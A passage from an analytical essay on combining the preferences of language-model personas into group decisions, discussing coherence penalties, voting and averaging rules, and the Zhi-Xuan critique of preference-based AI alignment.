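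Excluding incoherent personas can reverse a result even when the test for coherence is accurate. If 60 coherent personas favour the library by an average of 0.05 and 40 incoherent ones favour the bus route by an average of 0.1, the whole panel favours the bus route by 0.01, but excluding the incoherent personas makes the library the winner. The remaining personas may not be the most informative ones either, since the frightened persona that refuses every gamble would pass the test.

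Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using violations of the axioms as a penalty in training. The method needs no human labels because the model's own answers to invented problems reveal the contradictions. Andrews describes three penalties:

- For stated probabilities, the penalty is the profit that a bettor could guarantee at the model's expense. If a persona gives a 60% chance that a factory will open and a 60% chance that it won't, someone who bets against both in equal amounts gains 10 cents per dollar staked, whatever happens.
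- For purchases at different prices, the penalty is based on how much one would have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradictions between choices.
- For investments that pay out in different circumstances, a similar penalty is zero only if some set of beliefs and a utility function without any taste for risk could explain all the choices.

Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, because answers given in different roles need not be consistent. Contradictory answers to two paraphrases of a problem also count as violations, so the penalties would discourage framing effects.

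Only the investment penalty tests expected utility, and even a penalty of zero may not reveal the utility function that a panel needs. Suppose a persona thinks that rain is 80% likely and values winnings by their square, which makes it risk-seeking. At any prices, it makes the same investments in "rain" and "no rain" as a risk-neutral persona that thinks rain is 67% likely. Both get a penalty of zero, although their utilities and beliefs differ. Testing them on lotteries with stated probabilities would distinguish them.

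Andrews has not yet trained a model in this way, but cites relevant evidence. A 2025 study by Wen found that giving models roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made their purchases much less consistent, so training the default model may not be enough. More encouragingly, Aguiar and Kashaev improved a forecasting model's predictions of consumers' choices by training it on consistent artificial data, so making a model more coherent need not make it resemble people less.

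It matters which coherent preferences the model learns, because learning to maximise the average payoff would erase the difference between a cautious nurse and a reckless trader. Andrews accepts that "coherence is not enough" and intends the coherence penalties to supplement other training goals. For persona panels, the obvious supplement is a penalty for departing from the real person's answers, which will conflict with the coherence penalties whenever that person violates the axioms.

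Voting needs no utilities or common scale, but the group's preferences can still be incoherent. Suppose each of three plans, compared with doing nothing, raises a different persona's utility by 5 units and lowers the other two personas' utility by 1 unit each. A majority rejects every plan in favour of doing nothing. A lottery that gives each plan a one-in-three chance raises everybody's expected utility by (5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1 unit, so all three personas vote for it. The group then prefers the lottery to doing nothing but prefers doing nothing to each of the lottery's possible results, which is impossible for an expected-utility maximiser.

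Judging each plan by the median persona's gain has the same problem. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prove that a median measure they consider violates unanimity if, whenever it rejects two plans, it also rejects every lottery between them. They also point out that Harsanyi avoided Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining rankings partly by restricting people to expected-utility preferences. Arrow's theorem applies again if a researcher drops that restriction and returns to rankings.

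They favour averaging choice probabilities, which is less vulnerable to error when we don't know how strongly people feel. They state, without giving the proof, that if every group has some weight, this rule always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the highest possible total utility. Maximising a sum of utilities on the wrong scale can do arbitrarily badly. But averaging still relies on the expected-utility axioms, so it cannot correct a panel whose members share the Allais pattern.

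If the violations are small and the options are far apart, it seems most reasonable to fit the nearest utility function to each persona, as long as the researcher reports the fit separately for each type of question. For close decisions, it is more honest to keep a range of utilities for each persona and accept that the group will sometimes have no ranking.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

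Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider all of these repairs misguided. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment, which holds that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents should do so, and that AI systems should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

They also argue that people construct many of their preferences from reasons and values when a choice comes up, and that some of those values may have no common measure. A resident who can't say whether literacy matters more than public health may have no existing ranking to report. If a survey forces an answer, the resulting utility partly reflects the survey. This criticism applies more strongly to personas, because the model has to construct a preference from a few lines of description.

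Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to aggregation itself. The sum of people's stated preferences may not track their welfare or what is morally acceptable, and some of those preferences may be antisocial. Maximising the sum is computationally intractable, and people would have an incentive to misreport. Personas have no such incentive, but whoever writes their descriptions or decides how many personas represent each group may have an incentive to skew the result. People also use AI systems for many different purposes, and one combined preference suits few of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

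The paper covers a lot of ground and, by its own account, doesn't aim to prove any single thesis decisively. Its alternative also needs a way to settle disagreements about the standards. If residents can't agree on what a good assistant would do about the library, someone still has to weigh their views against each other.

Defenders of aggregation have a more direct reply to the evidence that people and personas violate the axioms. They argue that the axioms are standards for idealised preferences, the ones a person would have if fully informed and rational, not descriptions of actual choices. On this view, a persona's Allais pattern is an error to correct before aggregation, like a mistake in arithmetic. Pitis defends using the group agent's probabilities for everyone as a way of imposing such "ideal" preferences. He notes that when the agent is better informed than the people it serves,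 a compromise based on their own probabilities can leave them worse off.

Correcting a belief is easier than correcting an attitude to risk, because there is often a fact about how likely something is. To make its common-ratio choices consistent, a persona could switch to the 80% chance of $4,000 in the first choice or to the 25% chance of $3,000 in the second. The axioms require one of these changes but don't determine which. The economist and statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory included a version of Independence, first chose Allais's pattern and then revised one of his choices on reflection. That seems a good model for idealisation, but Savage was reflecting on his own choices. When a researcher asks a nurse persona to reconsider, the language model generates the nurse's conclusion, and it may generate the same conclusion for every persona.

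Harsanyi went further and argued that fully rational people would all agree on how to compare one person's situation, including that person's tastes, with another's. This agreement would supply the shared ranking that McCarthy and colleagues need, but they note that his argument has been heavily criticized and do not rely on it. If Harsanyi was right, a panel could still show what different people's lives and tastes are like, but it would not need its members' own views on how to weigh them.

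Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that ideal rationality requires expected utility. They argue that a rational agent's preferences need not fit any single utility function, so a person might remain undecided between literacy and public health however long they reflect. If they are right that rationality does not require Completeness, we can still use the theorem by Danan and colleagues to aggregate idealised preferences, as long as those preferences satisfy the other axioms. If a well-informed person could also reasonably keep the Allais pattern, idealisation does not restore Harsanyi's premises. The idealisation reply therefore needs a separate argument for Independence, which tests of how personas actually choose cannot provide.
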